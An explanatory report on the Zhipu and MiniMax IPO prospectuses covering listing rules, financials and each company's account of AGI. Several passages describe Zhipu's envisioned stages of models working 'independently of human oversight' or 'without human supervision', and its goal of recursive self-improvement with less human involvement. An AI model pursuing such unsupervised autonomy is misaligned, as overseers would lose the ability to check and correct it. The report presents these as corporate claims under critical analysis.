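# What the Zhipu and MiniMax prospectuses say about AGI, company culture and risk

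## The two companies and the rules for a Hong Kong prospectus

Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese artificial intelligence companies that listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange on 8 and 9 January 2026. Both build foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can serve as the base for many products. The most common kind is the large language model (LLM), trained mainly on text. A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound and video. Before offering shares to the public, a company must publish a prospectus, and its directors are legally responsible for the contents. These two prospectuses were the first from companies whose main business is foundation models. In them, the companies present their accounts and describe how they organise research, what could go wrong, and how they think about artificial general intelligence (AGI),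 meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do.

Zhipu, the older of the two companies, grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tang Jie, a professor of computer science there, led the team that founded it in June 2019, according to the financial news site 财经网 (*智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元*, 2026). The company is also known as Z.ai, and its models are called GLM. It sells access to them as what it calls Model-as-a-Service (MaaS), either in the cloud or through on-premise deployment, where the model runs on the customer's own computers. On-premise work brought in 84.8% of revenue in the first half of 2025, and the buyers are mostly companies and public bodies. For all of 2025, Zhipu had revenue of RMB724 million and a net loss of RMB4.72 billion. It has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, so it may not receive items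 covered by US export rules without a licence.

MiniMax is based in Shanghai. Its main operating company was registered in November 2021, according to *四年亏近27亿美元，2000亿AI巨头回A却被“泼冷水”？* (2026) by the business outlet 雷达财经, while China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* gives 2022 as the founding year. Its founder and chief executive, Yan Junjie, came from the Chinese AI company SenseTime. MiniMax sells mostly to consumers. Its best-known product is an AI companion, a chatbot character designed for ongoing personal conversation, called Talkie abroad and Xingye in China. Talkie/Xingye brought in 35.1% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and the video generator Hailuo AI brought in another 32.6%. Most of the rest came from developers and businesses that use MiniMax's models in their own products. In 2025 the company had revenue of US$79 million and a loss of US$1.87 billion,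 according to DoNews' *MiniMax*, a running list of headlines on the company. Most of that loss came from revaluing financial liabilities. China Daily reported the loss as 12.76 billion yuan, or 1.92 billion yuan without the revaluation.

### From draft to first trade

A company that wants to list in Hong Kong goes through a hearing before the exchange's listing committee. It then publishes a redacted, near-final prospectus, called the post-hearing draft, and publishes the final prospectus when the share offer opens. For these two companies, the sequence took three weeks. In the table, Zhipu's price and proceeds are from 财经网, MiniMax's price is from 雷达财经, and MiniMax's proceeds are from DoNews.

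| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hearing draft | 19 December 2025 | 21 December 2025 |
| Prospectus | 30 December 2025 | 31 December 2025 |
| First day of trading | 8 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| Offer price per share | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Money raised | HK$4.3 billion | HK$4.19 billion |
| Period of the accounts | January 2022 to 30 June 2025 | January 2022 to 30 September 2025 |
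| Currency of the accounts | renminbi | US dollars |

The last two rows are hard to compare between the companies because the "2025" figures cover six months for Zhipu and nine for MiniMax. Other facts in the filings have different dates. Zhipu counts its institutional customers (more than 8,000) at 30 June 2025, but counts the devices running its models (about 80 million) at the "latest practicable date", the Hong Kong filing term for a cut-off shortly before publication.

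Both companies listed under Chapter 18C of the exchange's Listing Rules, a route for "specialist technology" companies that opened in 2023. The ordinary rules offer three financial tests. One requires profits. A company without profits can qualify under the other two if it has annual revenue of at least HK$500 million and a large enough market value, though one of these also requires positive cash flow. Neither company could pass any of the three tests. Zhipu had revenue of RMB312 million in 2024, spent seven times that on research and development, and lost RMB2.96 billion. MiniMax reported 2024 revenue of US$30.5 million.

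Under Chapter 18C, the exchange instead considers whether the company works in an approved field, how much it spends on research, whether experienced outside investors have put money in, and its likely market value. The reasoning is that a company developing a new technology may need to spend heavily for years before it earns much, and that investors can judge this for themselves if the company tells them enough. A company with revenue below HK$250 million counts as "pre-commercial" and needs a higher market value. Zhipu was above this threshold, while MiniMax was just below it, with 2024 revenue of about HK$238 million.

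A Chapter 18C company must state near the front of its prospectus that it could not meet the ordinary listing tests and that investing in it carries particular risks. Zhipu and MiniMax both included this statement, in almost the same words.

### Who writes it and who answers for it

A company drafts its prospectus with its lawyers and a sponsor, an investment bank that must check the company's statements and vouch to the exchange that the company is fit to list. Zhipu's sole sponsor was the Hong Kong securities arm of China International Capital Corporation. The regulators do not guarantee the text. Zhipu, whose registered English name was then Knowledge Atlas Technology, published a notice on 19 December 2025 in which the exchange and the Securities and Futures Commission disclaim all responsibility for accuracy and the directors accept it "collectively and individually".

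Under Hong Kong's Companies (Winding Up and Miscellaneous Provisions) Ordinance, investors who subscribed for shares relying on a prospectus can claim compensation from the directors for losses caused by an untrue statement in it. Directors have a defence if they had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. Authorising a prospectus that contains an untrue statement can also be a crime, and leaving out something material counts as an untrue statement.

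This makes some parts of the documents much more reliable than others. A director who signs off a wrong revenue figure or staff count may be liable, whereas a belief about where AI is heading is very hard to prove untrue. Hong Kong prospectuses also carry a standard warning about forward-looking statements, which use words like "expect", "believe" and "aim". The company cautions that these statements are not promises, that events may turn out differently, and that it does not undertake to update them beyond what the law requires. Zhipu's statement that it expects to become profitable as revenue grows is forward-looking, and so is nearly everything either company writes about AGI.

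Zhipu took its market sizes and its own ranking from an industry report that it paid Frost & Sullivan, a consultancy, to write. This is normal practice in Hong Kong, and the consultancy has a reputation to protect, but the client pays and has a say in how to define the market. Frost & Sullivan and the directors also both took the view that Zhipu belongs to an approved Chapter 18C field. The sponsor based its own view on theirs, so it should not be counted as a separate endorsement.

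The post-hearing drafts are redacted because a company may not offer shares to the public until it has registered its prospectus. It blacks out whatever could turn the draft into an offer, including the price, the number of shares and often the words for investing and offering. MiniMax's draft, for example, refers to the risks "in [REDACTED] in the [REDACTED]". Zhipu's draft gives the controlling shareholders' stake before the listing, 33.03%, but leaves their stake afterwards blank. Knowledge Atlas Technology warned in its December notice that the offering might never happen and that investors should rely only on the registered prospectus. The drafts are still useful for how the companies describe their business and risks, but the prospectus prevails wherever the wording differs.

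### Selling and self-protection in one document

The same people sign every page of a prospectus, but its sections serve different purposes. The business section has to make investors want the shares. The risk factors, which describe what could harm the company, are there mainly to protect it if the share price falls and someone sues, because an investor will struggle to argue that the company hid a danger it had described at length.

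Both motives are evident within a few pages of MiniMax's summary. MiniMax first warns that it has made operating losses since it began, that its operations used more cash than they brought in, and that it may keep losing money and pay no dividends. It later reports that average spending per paying customer on its developer platform has fallen over the past two years, and calls this "a positive indicator of the successful expansion of our user base". That is plausible, because the number of paying customers rose from around 700 in 2024 to around 2,500 in the first nine months of 2025, and new customers tend to be smaller. But falling prices would also lower average spending, and MiniMax does not mention that possibility there.

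MiniMax writes in the overview that its products have served "over 200 million individual users", but explains in a note under the table that it counted registered accounts and activated devices and cannot guarantee that each one is a different person. It had an average of 27.6 million monthly active users, which is a better measure of how many people use the products.

Zhipu similarly says it was founded on the idea of pursuing AGI in China, but lists among its major risks that AGI research is at an early stage and that there is substantial doubt about whether anyone will achieve it. The two statements are compatible but have different purposes, so quoting only one would misrepresent the company.

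A confident claim in the business section is good evidence of how the company wants investors to see it, but weaker evidence that the claim is true. The risk factors have the opposite bias. Lawyers include remote dangers because adding a paragraph takes little effort, and they reuse much of the wording from one listing to the next, so readers can infer little about how likely an event is from the fact that a prospectus warns of it. Warnings that contain a date, a sum or a named law deserve more attention, since someone had to write them for this company. An awkward fact in the business section also deserves more attention, because the company had every reason to leave it out if it could.

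### What ChinaTalk found in the filings

Much of the English-language discussion of the prospectuses goes back to *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, a January 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. The article examines what both documents reveal about the companies' products, customers, computing suppliers and ideas. Its main contrast is between Zhipu, which sells models to institutions and has a large public-sector business, and MiniMax, which relies on consumer apps for its income but wants investors to think of it as a foundation-model company. The article concludes that each company described AGI in a way that suited its own products.

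Hong Kong prospectuses usually describe major customers and suppliers without naming them. ChinaTalk matched several of these descriptions to real companies, which is some of the most useful work in the article. For example, the author concluded from a registered capital of RMB213.1 million and two stock exchange listings that Zhipu's second-biggest customer in 2025 was "almost certainly" the Ningxia branch of China Telecom. These are good inferences, but Zhipu's directors have not vouched for them.

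The article also gives the wrong period for some of Zhipu's revenue. ChinaTalk wrote that Zhipu earned almost RMB18 million from on-premise work in Malaysia and Singapore, and RMB860,000 in the United States, in the first nine months of 2025. Zhipu's accounts, which end on 30 June 2025, show RMB17.9 million and RMB860,000 for the first six months. MiniMax's accounts cover nine months, so ChinaTalk probably mixed up the two filings' periods. The article also applies the nine-month label to its breakdown of on-premise revenue by type of customer, with 13.6% from telecommunications and 29.4% from other public-sector clients, and this presumably needs the same correction. The error affects estimates of annual revenue, because the same sum earned in six months instead of nine implies a yearly rate 50% higher.

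ChinaTalk made a similar mistake about MiniMax. It reported that 212 million customers used the company's products in the first nine months of 2025, but in the filing that is the cumulative total since the products launched. New users in those nine months numbered about 97 million. Neither error affects the article's wider argument, and it remains a good guide to the documents' contents, but its figures need checking against the filings.

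### Plans for Shanghai

Both companies remain listed in Hong Kong and are trying to add a listing on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's STAR Market, also called the Sci-Tech Board, which specialises in technology companies. A mainland listing starts with a period of "guidance", in which a securities firm prepares the company and its directors to follow the rules and reports to the regulator. The company then applies to the exchange and, after the exchange's review, needs registration by the China Securities Regulatory Commission.

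Zhipu is further along towards a mainland listing. It made a preliminary filing for one in April 2025, but then chose to list in Hong Kong first, according to ChinaTalk, to reach more overseas investors. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026), dated 1 June, sets out the board's proposal to issue A shares, which trade in renminbi on mainland exchanges, equal to 2% to 8% of the enlarged company. The board wanted RMB15 billion for the company's projects, with RMB12 billion for foundation models, RMB2 billion for the MaaS platform and the rest for working capital.

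On 17 June the Shanghai exchange published a guideline that opens one of the STAR Market's listing standards to large-model companies that do not yet have much revenue, the financial daily 上海证券报 reported in *科创板第五套标准扩围至大模型企业，智谱、MiniMax“回A”有望提速*. An applicant must show a clear technical advantage, the necessary state approvals, a large potential market and at least one model already in use at scale. The standard is similar in aim to Chapter 18C, and it gives companies a similar reason to describe their technology and market in generous terms.

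Zhipu's shareholders approved the plan on 22 June. When some media reported in early July that the company had withdrawn its guidance filing, Zhipu called the reports seriously inconsistent with the facts and said the guidance work was complete, according to 可's *智谱回应“A股上市辅导撤回”传闻* (2026). In September it sold new Hong Kong shares for HK$15.7 billion and issued RMB20.14 billion of convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares, according to the technology site 钛媒体's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026). Together these raised more than double what it hopes to raise in Shanghai. The company has since changed its registered English name to Z.AI Co., Ltd. Its monthly return filed under that name on 4 December, *智谱:股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), lists only Hong Kong shares and unlisted shares at the end of November, so the company had not yet issued any shares in Shanghai by then.

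MiniMax signed its IPO guidance agreement with CITIC Securities on 29 May 2026. Two days later it told the Hong Kong exchange that the IPO plan was preliminary and might not go ahead, and its shares fell 15.7% on the next trading day, 雷达财经 reported. MiniMax was still in guidance in the autumn. CITIC's second progress report covers 10 July to 13 October, according to 东方财富网's *MiniMax更新IPO辅导备案进展* (2026).

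## How Zhipu describes AGI and the stages leading to it

Zhipu says in the second sentence of its description of itself that it was founded to pursue AGI in China, and calls this a "bold idea". OpenAI, founded in 2015, already had the same goal, so "in China" limits the aim to the market where Zhipu can claim to have been early.

In the industry section, Zhipu contrasts artificial narrow intelligence, which can do only specific tasks, with AGI, which it says "matches and even surpasses human capabilities across all cognitive tasks". By this definition, a system that failed at one kind of mental work would not be AGI. Zhipu does not specify which humans it means, which matters because matching an average adult at mathematics is much easier than matching a professional mathematician.

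Zhipu is clearer about how to reach AGI. It puts LLMs "at the heart of this shift" from narrow to general AI, and argues that they are beginning to show the technical potential to approach general intelligence.

### Three faculties and the models assigned to them

Zhipu describes its task as teaching machines to think like humans. It says this requires three human faculties, and it groups most of its models by faculty.

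| Faculty | Type of model | Models in the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Deep thinking | Reflection and rumination models | GLM-Z1, GLM-Z1-Rumination |
| Cognition | Multimodal models | CogView (images), CogVideoX (video), GLM-4.5V (visual reasoning), GLM-Realtime (video calls), GLM-4-Voice (speech) |
| Tool use | AI agents | AutoGLM, AutoGLM-Rumination, CoCo |

Reflection and rumination models both use extra computing time before answering. Zhipu built GLM-Z1, the reflection model, for problems with a definite answer, such as in mathematics and logic. The rumination model is for open-ended questions, where it has to search for information, consider the results and search again. Agents go further and carry out tasks. AutoGLM, for example, operates phone apps and websites through their ordinary user interfaces, and CoCo automates work inside companies.

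All of these models build on Zhipu's GLM foundation models. The flagship in the filing is GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

The scheme works better as a way of organizing Zhipu's models than as a theory of the mind. Psychologists would count deep thinking as part of cognition, while Zhipu uses "cognition" for models that handle pictures, video and sound. Its coding model, CodeGeeX, belongs to a fourth category that doesn't correspond to any mental faculty, even though coding had become Zhipu's main source of revenue by the first half of 2026.

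### The five stages

The industry section also describes five stages of LLM development toward AGI. Zhipu does not assign each of its products to a stage, but the definitions make it fairly clear where most of them belong. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, has linked the second and third stages to training methods in remarks reported by the business magazine Asia Business Outlook.

At the **pre-training stage**, the model can understand and produce natural language and hold a basic text conversation. Pre-training is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict missing or upcoming text from a huge collection of documents. GLM-130B, which Zhipu released for anyone to download in 2022, is at this stage. Many companies had models at this stage well before the listing.

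In the **alignment and reasoning stage**, a model can work with several kinds of data, acts in line with human intentions, and can reason and plan. Zhipu expects this to make models safer and reduce hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Zhang connects alignment with supervised fine-tuning, where developers train the model further on examples of good responses. GLM-4.5V and GLM-Z1 fit the definition.

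Zhipu reports that GLM-4.5 scored 68.8 on a group of reasoning tests, where rival models scored between 63.5 and 74.2. It also reports that in September 2025 the model had the second-lowest hallucination rate in the world on a leaderboard that uses deliberately misleading questions. These results are decent evidence of reasoning and factual reliability, but they give investors little evidence about whether a model follows human intentions when it acts. Alignment is also a matter of degree, and Zhipu does not specify how much is enough.

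In the **self-learning stage**, the model uses tools and outside resources, such as other software or physical devices, to solve real problems. It plans and carries out tasks with many steps, and criticises its own work as it goes. Zhang links this stage to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts. AutoGLM and the rumination model are the clearest candidates for this stage.

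In the **self-perception stage**, the model operates "independently of human oversight" and forms its own attitudes and "simulated emotions" by observing and interpreting behaviour. Zhipu names no product or technique for this. It would also be hard to tell when a model had reached this stage, because chatbots can already express attitudes and emotions if a user asks them to play a character. A test would have to distinguish attitudes the model had formed for itself from those it had picked up from training data or a prompt, and Zhipu does not suggest how to do that.

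At Zhipu's **consciousness stage**, the model has some form of awareness of its internal processes and its surroundings. It can investigate scientific laws, answer philosophical questions, think systematically and organise. Zhipu says such models might become part of complex social structures or develop systems that organise themselves. It again names no product or technique.

Zhipu cites Frost & Sullivan, its paid industry consultant, as saying that there is no official standard but that the industry largely agrees on these stages. It offers two pieces of evidence for this, neither very strong.

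One is an analogy with human development, in which perception and language come first, then reasoning, and then self-awareness and abstract thought. Children do not develop in quite that order. They have emotions from infancy and usually recognise themselves in a mirror by the age of two, years before they can reason formally. Even if children did develop in that order, that would not mean software has to.

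The other is OpenAI's list of five levels, which Zhipu calls conversational, reasoning, autonomous, innovating and organisational AI. Zhipu's chief operating officer, Zhang Fan, had already pointed to these levels in June 2025 as a clear framework for where AI was heading, and TechNode's *It takes at least five years to understand any industry* (2025) described Zhipu as aligned with them.

Zhipu's and OpenAI's lists match fairly well for the first three steps, from conversation through reasoning to agents, but then they differ. OpenAI's fourth level is a system that produces new ideas, and its fifth is one that can do the work of a whole organisation. Zhipu's consciousness stage partly overlaps with both, since its description mentions scientific laws and organising ability, but it also includes attitudes, emotions and awareness, which OpenAI's levels do not. The agreement Zhipu describes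 therefore covers the stages it says it has already reached, and gives little support to the two that lie ahead.

### How much "self-learning" Zhipu can show

Zhipu claims in the risk factors to have "developed large models and agents across the first three stages". This is easy to accept for the first two stages, but whether it is true of the third depends on what "self-learning" means.

Zhipu's definition is weaker than the name, which suggests a model that improves through its own experience. A model can use tools, plan, and correct its mistakes without any change to its parameters. If AutoGLM presses the wrong button, notices and goes back, it has recovered from an error within one task, but the next user still gets the same model. Reinforcement learning does change the parameters, but it normally happens before release, on tasks and scoring rules that engineers have chosen, so "self"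 overstates the model's role there too.

The evidence in the filing is about how well the agents perform:

- GLM-4.5 scored 58.1 on a group of three agent tests, where rival models scored between 45.0 and 61.1.
- AutoGLM achieved what Zhipu calls state-of-the-art performance on AgentBench, a set of tests for agents.
- The version of AutoGLM released in August 2025 can finish a task on a remote computer while the user carries on using their own phone.

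In its summary, Zhipu describes AgentBench as a benchmark recognised in Stanford University's 2024 AI Index, but does not mention there that it came from the Tsinghua research group of Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie. In *大模型时代的认知智能*, a lecture on large models and cognitive intelligence, Tang presented it as a comparison of 25 models in eight environments, including an operating system, a database and a card game. The benchmark is less independent of Zhipu than the reference to Stanford implies, although other researchers can run it and its tasks are sensible ones for an agent.

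None of these results measures learning. To measure it, Zhipu would need to give a model a series of unfamiliar tasks and show that working on the earlier ones made it better at the later ones, without engineers retraining it in between. The filing's summary of the models and agents includes no such test.

So the claim is true under Zhipu's own definition but not in the ordinary sense of the words. It also does little to distinguish Zhipu from its competitors. By the end of 2025, several American and Chinese companies were selling agents that planned, used tools and checked their own work, so by that definition they would also have reached the third stage.

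### Consciousness as behaviour or experience

"Consciousness" can mean a set of abilities, such as monitoring one's own state, reporting on it and using the information to decide what to do. It can also mean experience, that is, that there is something it feels like to be the system. Outsiders can test for the abilities, but there is no agreed test for experience in a machine, and researchers disagree about whether software could have it.

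Nearly everything in Zhipu's definition is an ability that an observer could check: investigating scientific laws, answering philosophical questions and organising. Some of these are not very demanding, since an ordinary chatbot will answer a philosophical question, though not always well. Awareness is the exception, but "some form of" awareness is loose enough to cover a program that keeps track of its own processes. Similarly, the word "simulated" in the self-perception stage lets Zhipu predict emotional behaviour without claiming that a model will feel anything.

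Zhipu probably uses "consciousness" to mean a very capable and self-monitoring system, and takes no position on whether such a system has experiences. Another word would have been clearer, because readers are likely to take "consciousness" in its usual sense. A machine that had experiences would raise moral questions about how its owner should treat it, which Zhipu does not discuss alongside the definition.

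ChinaTalk called the prospectus "a surprisingly ideological document" and argued that Zhipu's business strategy follows from this view of how AI will develop. The description is fair, as few companies tell investors that their product may become conscious. The argument about strategy is harder to support, because a company with no opinion about machine consciousness could have adopted the same plan. The three strategies in the summary are to strengthen research on general-purpose models, improve the MaaS platform and attract talented people. Zhipu planned to spend about 70% of the net proceeds on the first.

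### What Zhipu warns investors about AGI

Two of Zhipu's risk factors deal with these ambitions. One is about research spending, which was RMB1.59 billion in the first half of 2025, more than eight times revenue. Zhipu warns that its research, "especially our investments in the development of AGI", may not bring the expected benefits. It also says it cannot guarantee reaching the self-perception and consciousness stages.

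The other is the warning that nobody may ever achieve AGI. Zhipu adds that the necessary breakthroughs may prove "unattainable regardless of collective or individual effort". If progress stalls, the company's earnings may not justify the time and money it has spent. The same paragraph is also partly promotional. It begins by stating that the industry widely expects continued research to lead to AGI, that this will greatly expand the market, and that Zhipu shares this belief.

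Both warnings cover the risk that Zhipu fails and the money produces nothing, but neither covers what could go wrong if it succeeded in building a system that operates without human oversight.

The two warnings also leave it unclear whether AGI requires all five stages. Zhipu presents the stages as steps towards AGI, which implies that AGI comes at or near the end. But it defines AGI by performance on cognitive tasks, and a system might match people at every such task without having attitudes, emotions or awareness. AGI could then arrive before the last two stages were reached. Zhipu does not say whether it thinks this is possible, so an investor cannot tell whether failing to reach the consciousness stage would also mean failing to reach AGI.

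### Zhang Peng and Tang Jie on the goal

Zhang Peng has described AGI in a way that would close this gap. He told Fang Sanwen, founder of the Chinese investment platform Xueqiu, that AGI has never had an authoritative definition. Geopolitechs published their conversation in English as *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. Zhang compared AGI to intelligence, which Alan Turing proposed judging by observable behaviour. He said that, on one view, AI counts as AGI once it reaches the average human level across a range of capabilities. Developers can then work backwards from each capability to the techniques they need.

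This definition does not include consciousness, and matching the average person is a much easier standard to meet than building AI that "even surpasses" human capabilities at everything. Zhang said that Zhipu has its own definition, but he offered the average-human standard as one view among several, so it may not be the company's.

He was also more confident about AGI than Zhipu is in the prospectus's risk factors. He told Fang that AGI can "in all likelihood" be achieved as long as people define it sensibly, and that the real question is how long it will take. His claim depends partly on the definition, because almost any goal is achievable if it is defined modestly enough. It does not strictly contradict the prospectus, where Zhipu uses a more demanding definition and has a legal reason to dwell on failure.

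Tang Jie, who is also Zhipu's chief scientist, wrote to employees on 8 January 2026, the day the shares began trading. "Enabling machines to think as humans has always been Zhipu AI's vision and aspiration," he wrote, as translated in Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. He promised a new model, GLM-5, for longer and more complex tasks.

Almost all LLMs use a design called the Transformer, which works out how each piece of a text relates to the others. According to TMTPost (2026), Tang also wrote that this design was showing its limits in long-context computation, memory and model updating, and that researchers needed to explore new structures. Zhang had told Fang that one of people's worries about current methods was a related problem called catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old knowledge as it learns new things.

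To learn from experience, a model in the self-learning stage would need a lasting memory and a way to update itself. Tang named both as weak points of the current design nine days after Zhipu published a prospectus in which it claimed to have models and agents in that stage.

Tang responded by setting up a new unit called X-Lab. TechNode's *Zhipu AI becomes the world's first public company centered on AGI foundation* (2026) reports that the unit will explore new model architectures and "new cognitive paradigms" and start new projects, which may involve hardware as well as software. The article links X-Lab to Zhipu's long-term plans for AGI. Its creation suggests that Tang does not expect making current models bigger to be enough to reach AGI, although he also said that GLM-5 would rely on further scaling.

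### What happened to the stages in 2026

Zhipu has published two sets of results since listing. The five stages and X-Lab do not appear in the business review or outlook of either set.

The first set came out in March 2026. In Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, the company kept its old mission and called "enabling machines to think like humans" its sole objective since 2019. It described itself as a laboratory "driven by the faith in AGI". In place of the stages it offered a formula:

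AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale

Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, and cloud customers usually pay by the token. Zhipu says that the upper bound of intelligence determines pricing power, while token consumption determines the size of the commercial value. The formula is therefore close to price multiplied by quantity, which is how any seller calculates its revenue, whether or not it ever comes near AGI.

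Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), published in August, gives a new sequence. Zhipu calls it a capability ladder and says that a company can only climb it in order.

| Rung | What the model delivers | What it needs to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | A single response | (starting point) |
| Coding | Code that runs | Results that someone can verify |
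| Agent | A completed series of steps | Long-range planning and recovery from errors |
| Co-work | Work ready for a professional to review | Enough reliability that the professional does not redo it |
| Autonomous AI | Continuous work on long-term goals without human supervision | The ability to judge whether its own output is correct |

Zhipu placed itself between the second and fourth stages. It considered coding done, was testing co-work in cybersecurity, and said its work in fields such as law was still early. It gave rough market sizes, from about US$100 billion for chat to US$5 trillion for co-work, and warned that nobody had independently verified them.

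The ladder follows Zhipu's products even more closely than the stages did, which supports ChinaTalk's argument that companies define AGI to suit what they sell. But it is also better for judging progress, because outsiders can check whether code runs or a lawyer has to redo a document, while they had no comparable way to check for self-perception.

Zhipu has kept some of the old content under new names. Autonomous AI, like the self-perception stage, works without human supervision, though Zhipu has dropped the attitudes and emotions. It has moved the scientific part of the consciousness stage into a new definition of AGI. Zhipu defines AGI as "the sum total of human intelligence" and expects it eventually to produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. Almost no individual human could do that, so the standard is now far above Zhang's average person and probably above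 the one in the prospectus.

Self-learning has come back in a stronger form. Zhipu's stated technical vision is "Fully Self Training", in which each generation of GLM trains in environments that the previous generation built. It describes three parts of this that have already begun:

- One model produces training material and another checks it. Automatic filters and spot checks by people follow.
- Agents turn real professional work into practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and other agents confirm that the tasks are solvable.
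- An agent running on GLM-5.3 helped engineers write and tune the software that serves a newer model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on Chinese chips. Zhipu reports that this halved the development time for some components.

This is much closer to self-learning than anything in Zhipu's prospectus, because the models contribute to changes in their successors. It is less clear how much they contribute. Zhipu says in one passage that the completed serving software tripled performance, and in another that it improved performance by 300%, which would mean quadrupling it. Neither figure separates the agent's work from the engineers'. Zhipu also acknowledges "a considerable amount of human intervention" in building the practice tasks and says many engineers are still involved.

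Zhipu calls the end point of this work recursive self-improvement and intends to keep reducing the human role in training. But it writes that humans must continue to judge what the models can do and how dangerous they are, and that it will invite outside institutions to carry out their own evaluations.

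## How MiniMax describes AGI and why it stresses multimodal products

MiniMax opens its overview of itself with the goal of AI that performs "the full range of human intellectual tasks", such as learning, reasoning, planning and generalising knowledge across fields. The overview does not use the term AGI, but in its *Company Profile* for investors, MiniMax says it aims to advance AI "towards AGI via our mission Intelligence with Everyone".

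ChinaTalk called MiniMax's goal "perhaps more modest and flexible" than Zhipu's. The two goals are almost the same in scope, since MiniMax's "the full range of human intellectual tasks" covers about as much as Zhipu's "all cognitive tasks". But MiniMax's definition sets a lower standard, because it only requires AI to "perform" these tasks, which a system could do badly, while Zhipu wants AI that matches or surpasses people. MiniMax also leaves out the emotions and awareness that Zhipu includes in the last two of its five stages. It measures progress using OpenAI's five levels, unchanged, and puts current models at the threshold of the third, agents. Zhipu claimed to have reached roughly the same point on its own scale.

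### The slogan and "technology as products"

"Intelligence with Everyone" could mean that everyone gets to use AI, or that everyone takes part in making it. The AI newsletter Turing Post stresses the "with" and interprets it as a promise that AI will be a partner and not just a tool. Yan Junjie has said he was partly inspired by his grandfather, who wanted to write a book and, Yan thought, could have done it with an AI partner. On its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, MiniMax uses both meanings, promising to build AGI "with everyone" and to make AI accessible "to everyone". In the prospectus summary it writes "intelligence for everyone", which is only about access. The Chinese slogan, which MiniMax vice president Mars Xue (2026) gave in *SHF2026|Mars Xue* as 每个人的智能, literally "everyone's intelligence", could have either meaning.

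Access depends mostly on price and distribution, and MiniMax has a reasonable case on access because it prices its models well below the leading American ones. The idea that users help make the AI is more ambitious, and MiniMax needs it to explain why a company pursuing AGI should run consumer apps.

MiniMax describes its way of doing business as "technology as products". It treats the model as the thing it sells and its apps as ways of delivering it. It expects products to improve mainly through better models and less through new features. ChinaTalk noted that both Zhipu and MiniMax repeatedly insist that the technology itself is the product, and wondered whether they wanted support for expensive research or credibility as frontier laboratories. MiniMax also had reason to stress its technology because a companion app and a video generator brought in about two-thirds of its revenue in the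 first nine months of 2025, and investors might otherwise have valued it as an entertainment business.

### From multimodal interaction to general intelligence

MiniMax does not set out its case for multimodal consumer products in one place, but the pieces fit together like this:

1. People interact through speech, images and video as well as text.
2. An AI with general intelligence therefore needs to handle all of these together.
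3. Consumer products that use all of them attract a large and varied public.
4. What those users do and say helps to improve the models, and better models attract more users.

Few people would dispute the first step in MiniMax's argument, which it asserts in half a sentence: "real-world human interaction is inherently multi-modal". It adds elsewhere that the content people see every day includes video and audio.

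The second step doesn't follow from the first, because how people communicate doesn't show what thinking requires. Someone blind from birth has general intelligence without ever having seen an image. MiniMax could have made a better argument from its own goal. Some intellectual work, such as reading a medical scan or editing a film, involves images or sound, so an AI that does all intellectual work must be able to handle both. But this argument mostly supports models that understand images, while Hailuo AI makes its money by generating video.

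MiniMax comes closest to arguing for generation in the industry section, where it describes human understanding and expression as "deeply intertwined and inseparable". On this view, one model should take in and produce every kind of data, but MiniMax offers no evidence that a single model would be more intelligent than several specialised ones. When it listed, it was selling separate models for text, video and speech. It planned to launch a "full-modal" model, M3, in the second half of 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax conference call* (2026). MiniMax now lists M4, H3 and H3 Image on its website, so it still sells more than one foundation model.

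Turing Post quotes Yan giving two other reasons. One is that AGI "must serve ordinary people, including the elderly and children", who may find it easier to talk than to type. This is a good reason to build a voice interface, but it concerns who can use an AI, not how intelligent the AI is. Yan also argues that consumer apps produce the "diverse, messy, creative data" that general intelligence needs, while business customers push a model towards narrow and predictable tasks. This argument does support the third and fourth steps, but it is missing from the prospectus summary.

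MiniMax has the user numbers to support the third step, but its reasoning is weakest at the fourth. It writes in the summary that its growing number of users "provides valuable feedback, enabling rapid product iteration and improvement". A product can improve without the model becoming more intelligent, for example if MiniMax fixes a menu that users found confusing. In the filing's most specific example, MiniMax was guided by feedback on its first Hailuo video model when it collected four times as much training data for the second and made the data more varied. The engineers may have learned from the feedback what kind of data to look for, but MiniMax does not report how much the new data improved the model, or whether any of it came from users.

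Yan himself doubts a simple version of this step. According to Turing Post, he says that the mobile internet's rule that more users make a better product does not directly apply to AI, and that "we're not optimizing for MAUs" (monthly active users). His two positions are compatible if the variety of users' requests matters more than the number of users. A few million people asking for unusual things might then teach a model more than a hundred million asking for the same thing. In that case, the size of MiniMax's audience would help its research much less than investors might assume, and would be valuable mainly for revenue.

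### The "Her" forecast

In the industry section, MiniMax also predicts a "'Her'-style moment" when "everyone has an AI companion that truly knows them" and helps in every part of their lives without being asked. It expects these companions to have emotional as well as intellectual intelligence and to form deep emotional bonds with their users.

In Spike Jonze's 2013 film *Her*, a lonely man falls in love with the AI assistant on his computer. He later learns that it is in love with hundreds of other people, and it eventually leaves him. MiniMax mentions only the appealing part of the story, and ChinaTalk called the company's framing of the social risks "hilariously naive", though the prospectus covers the legal risks of AI companions elsewhere.

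The forecast combines two products that MiniMax sold separately, the companion Talkie/Xingye and the MiniMax agent app. A companion that also books trips and drafts documents would be close to a general-purpose AI with a personality, so the forecast is probably the filing's clearest picture of what "Intelligence with Everyone" would look like in daily life.

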